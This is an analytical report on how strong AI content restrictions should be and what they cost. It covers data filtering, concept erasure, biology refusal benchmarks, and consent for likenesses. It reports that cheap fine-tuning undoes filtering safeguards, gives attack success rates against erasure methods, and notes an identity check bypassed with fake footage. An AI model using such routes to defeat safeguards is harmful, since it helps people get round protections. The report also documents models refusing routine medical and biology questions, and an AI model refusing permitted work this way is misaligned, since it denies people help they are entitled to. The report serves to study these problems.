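The size of the irreparable harm from one failure is therefore a better guide to how hard a restriction must be to defeat than either the ground for the restriction or reversibility alone. Those who would weigh only harm predicted roughly this. But the ground affects what counts as repair. A fair licence fee makes up for most of the publisher's loss, but it would not have satisfied Abigail Roberson. So a developer cannot tell whether a harm is reversible without knowing what the injured person is complaining about.

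The reason for a restriction also affects what counts as a failure. When someone makes a deepfake and keeps it private, a person who looks only at harm may see nothing to undo, but Benn and Kirkpatrick would say the wrong has already happened. On their view, the model must refuse to make the picture, and removing it quickly from websites is not enough, even if removal works perfectly.

### Serious discouragement

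European courts have had to decide how well a search engine must protect a personal right. Since 2014, people in the European Union have been able to ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name, such as one to an old newspaper notice about a debt. This is called delisting, and it is a form of suppression as this report uses the term. The newspaper's page stays online, and other searches can still lead to it.

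In 2015 the French data protection authority, CNIL, told Google to apply successful delisting requests to every version of its search engine worldwide. Google applied them only to its European versions, so a user in Paris might still find a delisted link through a non-European version. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Google did not have to delist links worldwide. It did have to delist them on the versions for all member states, and to take measures "preventing or, at the very least, seriously discouraging" people in those states from reaching them by searching for the name of the person who made the request.

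Serious discouragement can work despite some failures, because it mainly reduces the number of people who try. An employer who looks up a job applicant will rarely go to much trouble to see the search results shown on another continent, and most of the harm comes from casual searches like this. If one determined person finds the notice anyway, the applicant is still much better off than before. The same measures would be far less useful against someone who wants to start an epidemic, because he is unlikely to give up when a search takes a little more effort.

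The court took the wording from two of its earlier copyright judgments. *UPC Telekabel Wien* (2014) concerned an internet provider that had to block a website offering films without permission, and *McFadden* (2016) concerned a shop owner whose open Wi-Fi network somebody had used to share music. The judges therefore applied much the same standard to a film studio's property and to a private person's reputation. This is some evidence that the reason for a restriction does not determine how hard it must be to defeat, at least where harms build up gradually and no single failure is ruinous.

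The standard can also vary between restrictions imposed for the same reason. According to DataGuidance, CNIL pointed out after the ruling that European law does not forbid worldwide delisting, and that an authority can still order it when a particular person's rights justify it. The case for such an order would be much stronger for an intimate fake than for a notice about a debt.

The Munich court's decision on song lyrics is harder to explain by whether the harm can be reversed. Money could repair most of the songwriters' loss, so a court that considered only reversibility might have accepted a good output filter. But the statute gives the owner control over copies, and that right led the judges to set a strict standard and ban the copies in the model as well.

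### What filtering the training data achieves

The strictest standard is hardest to meet for open-weight models, because users can retrain them. Leaving the dangerous material out of the training data is the most promising safeguard so far.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on text. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents about biology that could help an attacker. The first filter, which needed little computation, flagged documents containing words typical of this material. In some versions, an AI model then judged the flagged documents. The strictest version removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. On one set of questions about biology that is related to dangerous topics but fairly harmless in itself, the filtered models did no better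 than chance, while their other abilities appeared unaffected.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on relevant scientific papers. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words and fragments of words), whereas safeguards added after training had generally failed within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard also wore off quickly when the researchers trained the model on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, but the filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge from this kind of training. A company that adapted a model with that safeguard for its own business might therefore remove the protection accidentally.

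This is a large improvement, but O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone who can carry out a hundred steps probably has the equipment and skill for thousands more. The researchers think getting suitable training material may be the real obstacle. The set they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to collect. A later estimate put the computing cost of undoing their safeguard at less than $100 for someone who already had the material.

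*Deep Ignorance* also reports that filtering does not stop a model from using information that the user supplies. The filtered models answered biology questions well when the relevant passage came with the question. An additional safeguard helped, but none of the combinations in the study withstood further training and supplied passages together. Similarly, an image generator that never saw the teacher during training can still depict her if a pupil uploads her photograph.

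The other problem concerns general tendencies, such as writing abuse or going along with harmful requests. In earlier studies, models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the data, and less well for behaviour that requires no particular facts. If they are right, filtering is suited to withholding technical details about a virus, and perhaps the exact text of a novel. It is much less suited to preventing sex scenes, because a model trained on thousands of ordinary love stories could probably still write one.

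Filtering also doesn't always remove as much knowledge as it did in *Deep Ignorance*. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text about weapons of mass destruction from the training data. The model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge, measured relative to random guessing, fell by 33%, so much of that knowledge remained.

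Specialised biology models are a harder case. A protein language model learns from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained such models with and without virus proteins in the training data, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and several universities and research groups.

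The filtered models were worse at filling in hidden parts of viral proteins, and the larger ones were also worse at predicting the effects of mutations on those proteins. Their performance on other proteins hardly changed. The gap on viral proteins grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, predictions of mutation effects improved 36% as much with filtering as without it on viral proteins, and 99% as much on other proteins. These figures are averages, though, and most of the loss came from a single family of viruses.

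But Maiwald and colleagues also restored almost all of the lost performance by training the models further on the missing proteins. Even for the largest model, the computing cost was less than $80. The cost rose with model size, so it may be an obstacle for much larger models. The training material is easy to obtain in this case, because most of the relevant sequences are public. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes the safeguard as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

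GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly concludes that filtering slows down or deters people who want to misuse biology models but does not stop them outright. That is close to the serious discouragement that the CJEU accepted for search results. Discouragement may be enough for a notice about an old debt, but a developer who relies on it to prevent an epidemic needs other protections too. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the data. They find controlling access to the data encouraging because a model without data on one family of viruses learned little about it from other families.

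Withholding a biology model altogether may also become less effective. Some developers publish only a partial description of a biological tool, partly to limit misuse. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), the AI Security Institute describes a test of whether AI agents can recreate such tools from limited public information, and it expects the agents to get better at this. A restriction that would take an expert team months to defeat this year may later take an amateur with a good agent only a few days, even if the developer changes nothing.

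### One score for a style, a singer and nudity

Researchers often use the same method to erase concepts from image generators for very different reasons. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove Van Gogh's style, the singer Taylor Swift and nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

An image generator of this kind starts with random noise and removes a little of it at a time until a picture appears. Most earlier erasure methods change how the model responds to certain words in the prompt. The model no longer paints like Van Gogh when asked to, but it may still have the ability, and an attack that uses no words can often bring the style back. Xiang and colleagues therefore train the model on pairs of pictures. One picture contains the unwanted concept, and the other is a copy edited to remove it. The edit makes a painting look realistic, replaces Taylor Swift's face with an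 invented one, or puts clothes on a naked person. They train the model to move from a noisy version of the original towards the edited copy, both with the caption and without any text. After training with captions alone, the wordless attack still recovered Van Gogh's style 66% of the time. Adding the training without text reduced this to zero.

They then tried seven known attacks on each erased model. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack worked best. It also includes STEREO, an earlier method built to resist attacks, for comparison.

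| Model | Van Gogh's style | Taylor Swift | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 96% | 100% | 70.5% |
| After STEREO | 46% | 94% | 47.5% |
| After VisualErase | 0% | 8% | 0.1% |

These are impressive results for a method that takes about 14 minutes on a single chip to erase a style. The zero is uncertain because each attack was tried on only 50 cases, and a true success rate of up to about 6% could produce no successes in 50 tries. The 8% may be too high. The software identified eight pictures from three of the attacks as Swift, but Xiang and colleagues judged that none resembled her. That does not explain the wordless attack's 6% success rate. None of the seven attacks retrains the model, so the results do not show whether the erasure would survive retraining, which undid the filtering of the protein models.

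Other recent work suggests that the problem is not solved for newer kinds of models. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) report the lowest attack success rate among the methods they compared on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but they change only the part of the system that reads the prompt and leave the part that draws the picture as it was, so this is fairly pure suppression. In *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) reduced the share of video frames containing a French horn from 70.4% to 7.8%. The best earlier method reached only 26.8%, but a horn still appeared in about one frame in thirteen with the new one.

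Engineers have good reason to use one measure for all these concepts. The measure shows whether a method removes its target, and researchers can compare methods only if they run similar tests. But the three figures for VisualErase are not quite on the same scale, because a different program checked for each concept. One classified paintings by style, another recognised celebrities' faces, and the third detected explicit nudity.

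The larger problem is that a successful attack means something different in each column. Copyright does not protect style, and Van Gogh died in 1890, so even his paintings are out of copyright. A user who gets around the restriction to generate a starry sky in his style has wronged nobody. If protecting property is the only reason for the restriction, a 0% success rate means the developer has blocked every attempt to make a lawful picture.

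The software checks only whether the face is Taylor Swift's, not whether the picture is objectionable, so it counts a picture she has licensed, an illustration for a news story and a fake endorsement as equal failures. An 8% failure rate might be tolerable for pictures of her holding a beer but would be much too high for sexual ones. The nudity test, conversely, does not distinguish real people from invented ones. Preventing intimate fakes requires stopping the model from combining a particular person with nudity, but Xiang and colleagues report results only for each concept separately.

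A single measure makes sense for comparing erasure methods, but no single score is good enough for every restriction. A developer first has to decide which pictures count as failures and how much irreparable harm each would do. Pictures in Van Gogh's style would do none, so the developer could leave the style in the model.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Testing whether the moral ground for a restriction matters apart from the harm requires pairs of cases that differ only in that ground. Suppose a chatbot could leak a novelist's unpublished draft or another person's private diary, and both leaks would be equally permanent and distressing. If judges or ordinary people consistently demanded a stronger safeguard for the diary, they would be giving weight to something besides the size and permanence of the harm. If they demanded the same safeguard for both, the ground would matter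 only because it usually predicts how much harm a leak does. A survey could not prove their judgement correct, but neither side has much else to support its view.

Other disagreements depend on facts that somebody could collect. If records of removals under the TAKE IT DOWN Act showed that platforms usually removed fakes before anyone copied them, then quick removal would prevent more of the harm, and a somewhat higher failure rate would be acceptable in an image generator. If copies kept reappearing for years, there would be a stronger case for preventing the generator from making the image at all. Companies that run chatbots could also publish how often people whose accounts they close come back and try again, so that n could be estimated from data instead of guessed.

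Safeguards would be easier to compare if testers reported the cost of defeating them as well as the success rate. An independent team could get the same budget and the same month to defeat a copyright filter, a block on intimate fakes and a restriction on virology, including by retraining if the model is open. It would record the cost of the first success and of each later one. A restriction that costs $80 to defeat once and nothing afterwards is very different from one that costs $80 every time, even if their success rates in a test are the same.

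The hardest fact to establish is how often a breach leads to a catastrophe. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well their models predict properties of viral proteins, and note that no benchmark yet connects such scores to the risk of an attack. Without one, a developer can show that a filter has made a model worse at virology, but not how much it has reduced that risk.

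## How much innocent use may be lost

Suppose people send a chatbot 1,000,000 requests about biology, and 100 of them are dangerous. Even a filter that catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks only 1% of the others would block 99 dangerous requests and 9,999 innocent ones. Only about one blocked request in a hundred would be dangerous, because the base rate, the share of all requests that are dangerous, is so low.

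To decide whether the filter is worth having, let H be the harm averted by stopping one dangerous request and V the value lost by blocking one innocent request. The filter does more good than harm if 99 × H exceeds 9,999 × V, which means that H has to be more than 101 times V. In general, if b is the base rate, t the share of dangerous requests the filter stops and f the share of innocent requests it blocks, the filter is worthwhile when

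H / V > (f / t) × (1 − b) / b

This is Anderljung and Hazell's test with the terms rearranged. The base rate affects the answer enormously, even if the filter stays the same.

| Share of requests that are dangerous | H must exceed V by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 101 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 2 | about 0.01 |

A developer also has to compare each filter with the next best one, not just with having no filter. Refusing every biology request would stop all 100 dangerous ones and lose all 999,900 innocent ones. That is better than having no filter if H is more than 9,999 times V. But if the developer already has the filter described above, refusing everything stops only one more dangerous request and loses another 989,901 innocent ones. H would have to be almost a million times V to justify that.

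### Applying the rule to each ground

For help with a virus, H is the chance that an answer leads to an epidemic, multiplied by the damage. If the chance is one in a billion, the epidemic would kill ten million people, and a life is worth $10 million, then H is $100,000. If V, the value of an innocent answer, is $5, H is 20,000 times V, which easily justifies the filter but not the ban. If the chance is one in 10,000, H is $10 billion and even the ban is justified. Nobody knows which estimate of the chance is closer, and V is uncertain too, because an innocent request might lead to a vaccine.

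For a chapter of a novel, H is at most a lost sale. If the sale is worth $10 and an innocent answer about a book is worth $1, the filter is worth using only if at least about one request in a thousand would infringe copyright. A filter that looks only for long word-for-word passages can do better, because it will rarely block a summary or a parody by mistake.

Many requests to undress somebody in an uploaded photograph are objectionable. If half are, refusing them all does more good than harm as long as an intimate fake harms its victim more than an innocent picture benefits its maker. A blanket refusal to depict politicians is harder to defend. Even if a harmful fake does 500 times as much damage as an innocent picture does good, the refusal does more good than harm only if more than about one request in 500 would produce such a fake.

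The sex scene has no obvious H, unless we count the kind of distress that Hart thought we should ignore. A filter on children's accounts could pass the test, but without an H, no filter on adults' accounts can, however accurate it is.

### Why a rights theorist rejects the sum

Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights are constraints on what we may do to people, not one more quantity to maximise. Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps over ordinary arguments about the general good. Someone who holds either view would object to the rule whatever the figures were. If enough people enjoyed making harmless pictures with an undressing tool, V multiplied by their number would exceed the harm to the women it was used against. The rights theorist would say that other people's amusement does not justify wronging these women, and that the women get none of the benefit anyway.

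Innocent users may have rights as well. In *Butler* and *Ashcroft*, the Supreme Court protected adults' access to lawful material without estimating how many of them would miss it. But those decisions restrict only governments. A nurse usually has no claim, in Hohfeld's sense, to an answer from a company, so the company may be foolish or overcautious in refusing her without violating her rights. Her position is stronger if a law forces the company to refuse.

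Rights theorists can still use the sum when neither side has a right at stake, such as when choosing between two filters that protect the teacher equally well but block different numbers of holiday photographs. Nozick also left open whether rights may give way to prevent a catastrophe, so the disagreement over the virus may be small in practice. It is much larger over the actor and the teacher, because adding up everyone else's convenience could deprive them of a protection they never agreed to give up.

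### Medical exams and rare diseases

The best measurements of lost innocent use concern biology. In July 2026, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues tested Anthropic's most capable public model on eight sets of medical and biological questions (*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*). They counted refusals separately, while most studies of this kind score them as wrong answers.

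Fable 5 refused 222 of 1,273 questions (17.4%) from MedQA, which resembles the American medical licensing exam. It refused 20% of a set of questions about published biomedical research and 41.5% of a set about microscope images of tissue. On RareBench, where the task is to list ten possible rare diseases from a patient's symptoms, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases (99.4%). Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused no more than 0.4% of MedQA and none of RareBench.

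The refused questions were not especially hard. Fable 5 got no credit for 258 MedQA questions, and all three other models answered 215 of those correctly. When it answered, it was right 96.6% of the time. About 92% of its refusals on MedQA involved the basic science that students learn before they see patients, compared with 45% of the questions it answered.

The refusals on RareBench are harder to explain. Okonkwo and colleagues suspected that the cause was their instructions, which told the model that it was a clinical decision support system, but with plainer wording the model still refused 1,011 of the 1,115 cases. It refused nearly all the cases from a collection dominated by severe metabolic disorders of childhood, such as phenylketonuria, but only about half of those from a collection where the cases it answered were mostly adult autoimmune diseases. (The paper attributes these shares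 to the original wording, but the counts match the second test.) The model also answered two cases of Marfan syndrome and refused a third. Okonkwo and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, because they asked each question only once per wording and could not see inside the system.

How much a user loses from a refusal depends on what they get instead. Anthropic had said that an older model, Opus 4.8, would handle blocked requests. That never happened in this study, which used the programming interface, so refused questions went unanswered. Opus 4.8 scored 95% on MedQA, so a student whose question went to it would have lost very little. On RareBench it listed the correct disease first in 27% of cases, which is poor but much better than no answer.

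### Anthropic's reply

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The average could be that low even if the safeguards blocked almost all use of the model for biology. If 3% of sessions concern biology and the safeguards block all of those and no others, they trigger in only 3% of sessions.

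In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained that the company had intended roughly this. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at launch because its tests suggested that the model could give an attacker significant help. It expected many false positives and knew that they would frustrate biologists, but the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months, including from people with no interest in biology.

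This is a reasonable argument for using the filter at launch. Biologists could keep using the older models, so they were no worse off than before, and everyone else got a better one. The argument is weaker for keeping such a filter in place for long, because the loss grows as people come to rely on the newer model.

The August update reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its filter allows, consulted outside experts and retrained the filter on new examples. It says the new version still generally catches harmful content. The filter still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it does not suit professional drug development. It also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. The company cites captopril as an example of how hard it is to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because scientists developed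 this blood-pressure drug by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

If the new filter catches nearly as many dangerous requests as the old one, most of the blocks it eliminated had prevented very little. But the old filter's wider margin may have stopped some attackers who disguised their requests as ordinary research, and a test with undisguised requests would not show that. The model card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which SecureBio quotes, says that Anthropic has continued to reduce false positives since Fable 5.1.

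### Losing less without letting more through

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) measures how often models answer biology prompts they should refuse and refuse ones they should answer. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts, of which a model should refuse 398 for ordinary users and answer the other 144. Most of the 52 models tested answered more than 98% of the prompts they should answer, but the most cautious models answered fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, refused 96.4% of the hazardous prompts but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones.

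SecureBio has since repeated the test regularly. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the permitted prompts on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. xAI's Grok 4.7 answered more of the permitted prompts, between 97% and 99%, but its refusals of hazardous ones fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month.

The change in Opus 5.5 can be judged without weighing H against V, because the model answered about 28 more of the 144 permitted prompts with almost no measurable loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on the hazardous prompts instead. Its refusal rate on them rose from 45.5% to 73.5% between two runs, while its answers to the permitted prompts hardly changed. Both a consequentialist and a rights theorist should welcome changes like these.

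Choosing between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 does require a judgement about harm. If their latest scores applied to the million requests in the opening example, Opus would stop 19 more of the dangerous requests than Grok and block about 413,000 more of the innocent ones. Choosing Opus is worthwhile only if H is more than about 22,000 times V. The real threshold is probably much lower, because the specialists deliberately wrote many of the permitted prompts about subjects close to the boundary, such as virology and biosafety, and few people who ask a chatbot about biology want to know about either.

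H also depends on what an attacker can do after being refused. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts. They recorded only whether a model supplied the requested content, not whether it was correct, so a weaker model's answer may be much less useful to an attacker. But if that answer is good enough, a stricter developer's refusals avert less harm and still deny its innocent users just as much help.

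### Why refusal rates mislead

A model that refuses most requests about dangerous organisms may also refuse harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set ask for the same protein-design task but change the target. In one set, for example, the task is to design a molecule that binds to a target, and the three targets are a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and a bacterial toxin.

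Each model's score, called Youden's J, is the share of high-risk prompts it refused minus the share of harmless prompts it refused. Kimi K2.6 refused more than any of the other 18 models, but its J was only about 0.04 because it refused nearly everything. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by refusals. It refused 81.7% of the high-risk prompts and 3% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of the harmless prompts, compared with 33% for the previous version. Both versions refused every high-risk prompt, so the newer version's extra refusals didn't catch any more of them.

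J is a better guide than the refusal rate, but it implicitly treats one percentage point of missed hazards as being as bad as one percentage point of blocked innocent requests. In the opening example, that is correct only if H is 9,999 times V. Someone who thinks H is larger than that should prefer a stricter model than the one with the highest J.

A model also shouldn't necessarily refuse every high-risk prompt. A molecule that binds to a toxin, for example, could be the start of an antidote. Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote 15 separate prompts whose explicit goal is to make something more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6, Grok 4.20 and the four Claude models refused all of these, while three other models refused almost none. Counting only refusals also treats a partial answer with caveats the same as full help, and nine of 18 leading models often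 gave such partial answers to high-risk prompts.

### Alarming words and hidden hazards

Many filters appear to react more to a request's wording than to the biology involved. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that conceal a hazard. In one routine task, the agent is asked for molecules that would bind to cobra toxin, a possible first step toward an antivenom. In one hazardous task, the agent is asked to help produce a protein without being told what it is, and could discover that the protein is toxic only by examining the attached file.

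Across 16 combinations of model and software, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. On these tasks, f is larger than t, so the developer would have done better to refuse requests at random. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91), as one would expect if words like "pathogen" set off the filters.

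Wintermute and colleagues wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words and chose routine tasks that often contain them, so the result does not mean that filters are worse than chance on ordinary requests. But a trained scientist who wants to misuse a model can avoid those words too, and an honest one has no reason to.

Most of the refusals came from filters that acted before the model considered the request. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%. When Wintermute and colleagues instead asked the models to judge whether each task was safe, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous ones, up from 13%. The improvement is small, and it is based on few cases because the filters still blocked many tasks first. It suggests that developers might reduce both kinds of error by letting a model examine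 the attached data, though this would take more time and computing power than checking the words.

### Bare feet, namesakes and health pages

Image models can lose innocent uses without refusing any requests. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong et al., 2026) tested methods for erasing nudity, guns and several other concepts from Stable Diffusion. The original model drew a recognisable camera in 92.5% of tests, but in only 39.7% after an earlier method had erased guns, presumably because people hold guns and cameras in similar ways. A user of that altered model would have received bad pictures of cameras and no explanation. The paper's own method kept the figure at 92.1%, so much of the loss was avoidable.

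Li and colleagues' test for nudity counts exposed feet, armpits and bellies as well as genitals, so a picture of someone in sandals could be scored as a failure to erase nudity. One of the test prompts asks for a painting of a female body by the seventeenth-century painter Artemisia Gentileschi. The test doesn't measure what users lost, and Li and colleagues show that their model can still draw people doing yoga or taking a shower. But engineers who want a good score have a reason to remove bare feet, which few communities find indecent.

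Neither Li and colleagues nor the biology studies measure how often AI models refuse parodies, public-domain works or questions about sex education. Older filters give some idea of how often this might happen. YouTube's Content ID system, which compares uploads with files from copyright owners, made more than 720 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them but won about 60% of the disputes, so at least two million claims were invalid. The true number is probably higher, since many people with a good case never dispute a claim.

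The physician Caroline Richardson and colleagues tested the web filters that American schools and libraries used in 2002 to block indecent sites. At the mildest setting, the filters blocked 87% of pornographic sites and 1.4% of health sites. The strictest setting blocked only slightly more pornography, 91%, but it also blocked 24% of the health sites. Even the mildest setting blocked about 10% of the health sites that came up for some searches on sexual topics, including homosexuality.

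Filters that protect individuals can also affect other people with the same names. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. A filter that blocked every picture of "Chris Evans" to protect the actor would likewise affect the thousands of other people with that name. Political satirists would lose more from a filter that worked perfectly, for the reasons critics give against the NO FAKES Act.

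### Who bears the loss

The rule with H and V counts 9,999 blocked requests the same, whoever sent them. If a filter blocks 1% of innocent requests and its mistakes are spread evenly, each user loses one answer in a hundred and can probably rephrase the question. But if all the mistakes concern one subject, the people who need that subject lose the tool altogether. This would have happened to the parents of a child with a metabolic disorder if Fable 5 had treated their questions as it treated RareBench.

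Researchers can often go elsewhere, with some inconvenience. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models how a soap-like plant compound helps remove human DNA from patients' samples so that doctors can look for microbial DNA. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. Quick judged that the two best answers came from open-weight models, and one of those answers cost five cents. This is a single question, but it shows how a strict filter can send honest scientists to models with few safeguards. The developer then prevents no harm and loses the chance to notice any user who is not honest.

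Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 without some of its safeguards. This option helps a university laboratory more than a patient reading about her own illness.

Patients and researchers blocked by a hazard filter still benefit from it, since an epidemic could kill them too. The artist who wants to paint nudes and the gay teenager who cannot find a page about his health get no such benefit from a decency filter, which restricts them to protect other people's sensibilities. Repeated errors against the same minority are also worse than the same number spread at random, because they suggest to its members that their ordinary lives are obscene. A developer should therefore report the false positive rate for each subject and group of users, as well as the average.

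### Facts that would help, and one they cannot settle

The most useful missing number is the base rate. A developer could take a random sample of 1,000 blocked requests, have specialists read them under strict confidentiality, and publish how many were dangerous. If ten were dangerous, the filter would be about as precise as the one in the opening example. A sample of requests that the filter let through would help estimate how many dangerous ones it misses, though that sample would have to be very large if only one request in 10,000 is dangerous.

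V is easier to study. Developers could record whether blocked users rephrase the question, accept an answer from the older model, or leave. They could also unblock a random half of users and see whether they solve their problems faster than the rest, but only for subjects in the safety margin that specialists agree are harmless, because some other blocked requests might help to start an epidemic.

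For copyright, consent and decency, researchers could use matched prompts, as RefusalBench does. One pair might ask for the 1928 Mickey Mouse and for a later version still in copyright. Another might ask for a satirical speech by a governor and for a fake endorsement in his voice, and a third for advice on contraception and for an explicit story. Researchers could then easily identify a model that refused both prompts in each pair, even if its overall refusal rate looked modest.

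Even perfect figures would not settle how much it matters who bears a filter's mistakes. Suppose a filter plainly does more good than harm in total, but nearly all its mistakes affect people with one rare disease. Someone who judges filters by their total effect would keep it until a better one was available. Someone who thinks no one should bear more than a fair share of the burden might accept a slightly less effective filter that spread its mistakes more evenly.

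## Who may lift a restriction

A developer whose filter blocks innocent people can lift the restriction for particular users or uses instead of weakening it for everyone. For example, a brewery could get a picture of an actor who has signed a release, and a vaccine laboratory could get answers about viruses. Someone must have the authority to grant these exceptions.

One simple argument is that the reason for a restriction determines who may lift it. The actor and the novelist can each permit what would otherwise wrong them, but nobody can accept the risk of an epidemic on everyone else's behalf. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, a property rule protects the actor and the novelist, and an inalienability rule protects everyone from epidemics. Restrictions based on decency are harder to classify because people disagree about whom an indecent story wrongs, if anyone.

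The law already departs from this argument. It limits the terms on which an actor can license her face, and it sometimes prevents a songwriter from refusing a licence. Some people also get help with dangerous biology, although nobody has consented on humanity's behalf.

### When a signature counts

Medical ethics and data protection law largely agree on what makes consent valid. The person must be capable of deciding, know what she is agreeing to, be free to refuse, and indicate that she agrees. European data protection law requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and to be as easy to withdraw as to give.

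A release that covers any use of an actor's face, in any medium, forever, isn't specific enough for her to know what she has agreed to, because the studio could put her in films that nobody has written yet. During the Hollywood actors' strike of 2023, the actors' union said that studios wanted to scan extras for a day's pay and reuse the scans indefinitely, which the studios denied. The agreement that ended the strike requires consent and a reasonably specific description of the intended use. Freedom to refuse is harder to write into a contract, because an extra who expects to lose the job if she declines the scan will probably sign.

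The 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act set similar conditions. An adult's licence for a digital replica had to be in writing, include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and last no more than ten years. A child's licence could last five years at most, needed a court's approval, and ended when the child turned eighteen.

These limits give even the living actor less than a pure property rule. Calabresi and Melamed note that a society may want everyone to have a minimum of certain goods, such as education or bodily integrity, whatever they would choose, and that it then has to make the entitlement inalienable. The ten-year cap does this for control over one's own face. It also prevents an actor from selling a thirty-year licence for a large sum, even if they would gladly do so. The cap is easiest to defend for people at the start of their careers, who have the least bargaining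 power and the least idea of what their faces will be worth.

A licence differs most from other kinds of consent in how it can be withdrawn. A person can withdraw consent to sex at any moment, and the other person must stop. But if the actor changes her mind after the brewery has printed its posters, the brewery has already spent money relying on her signature. It seems fair to hold her to a specific advertisement that she understood, but much less fair to hold her to new pictures that the brewery makes every week from the same scan.

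### Faces in Sora

OpenAI tried to build most of these conditions into Sora, a video app launched on 30 September 2025. A user who wanted to appear in videos first recorded a short clip of her face and voice, which OpenAI also used to check her identity. She then chose who could depict her: only herself, people she approved, mutual followers, or everyone. She could see any video that included her, even an unpublished draft, and she could delete it or withdraw her permission.

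This was a real property rule for faces, applied person by person. But the permission could be too broad, because someone who chose "everyone" had agreed to let strangers depict her in scenes she had never imagined. Within a week OpenAI let users add instructions, for example to keep their likeness out of political videos. Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes, said it had got past the identity check within a day by using fake footage of well-known people. Users who withdrew permission also could not remove copies that others had already downloaded.

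### Heirs and the dead

Sora gave the dead much less protection than the living, who had to opt in. The dead could not record a clip, and OpenAI chose to allow realistic videos of historical figures without anyone's permission rather than ban them. Users soon made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that OpenAI called disrespectful, and on 16 October 2025 it paused depictions of him at his estate's request. It said that representatives of other recently deceased public figures could also opt out on their behalf.

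King's heirs had established a right of this kind decades earlier. After a company sold plastic busts of him without permission, Georgia's Supreme Court held in 1982 that the right of publicity survives death and passes to heirs, even if the person never used his fame commercially while alive. It is unclear whether the heirs exercise this right on King's behalf, as a trustee would, or own it themselves.

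Whether heirs act as owners or as trustees matters when they give permission. In 2018 a Super Bowl advertisement for Ram trucks used a recording of one of King's sermons, with the approval of the company that manages his estate's rights. Elsewhere in the sermon, King warned his listeners about advertisers who persuade people to buy things, including cars. An owner may license the recording to a truck maker for a high enough price, but a trustee would have to ask whether King would have agreed, and on this evidence he probably would not have.

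The right of publicity has roots in both commerce and dignity, which lead to different conclusions about what heirs may permit. On the commercial view, heirs may sell the rights to a famous voice to someone their father disliked, just as they could sell his house. On the dignity view, their power is narrower. They are well placed to object for him, but if the wrong is making him appear to say what he would have rejected, their consent doesn't put it right. Robin Williams avoided some of this uncertainty by restricting the use of his image for 25 years after his death.

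The 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act mostly followed the commercial rationale. The right lasted ten years after death. Heirs could renew it for five-year terms, up to a total of seventy years, but only if they showed that they had recently authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness. A family that withheld a dead singer's voice out of respect would therefore lose the right sooner than one that licensed it. This condition makes sense for keeping valuable property in use, but it undermines the aim of protecting the singer.

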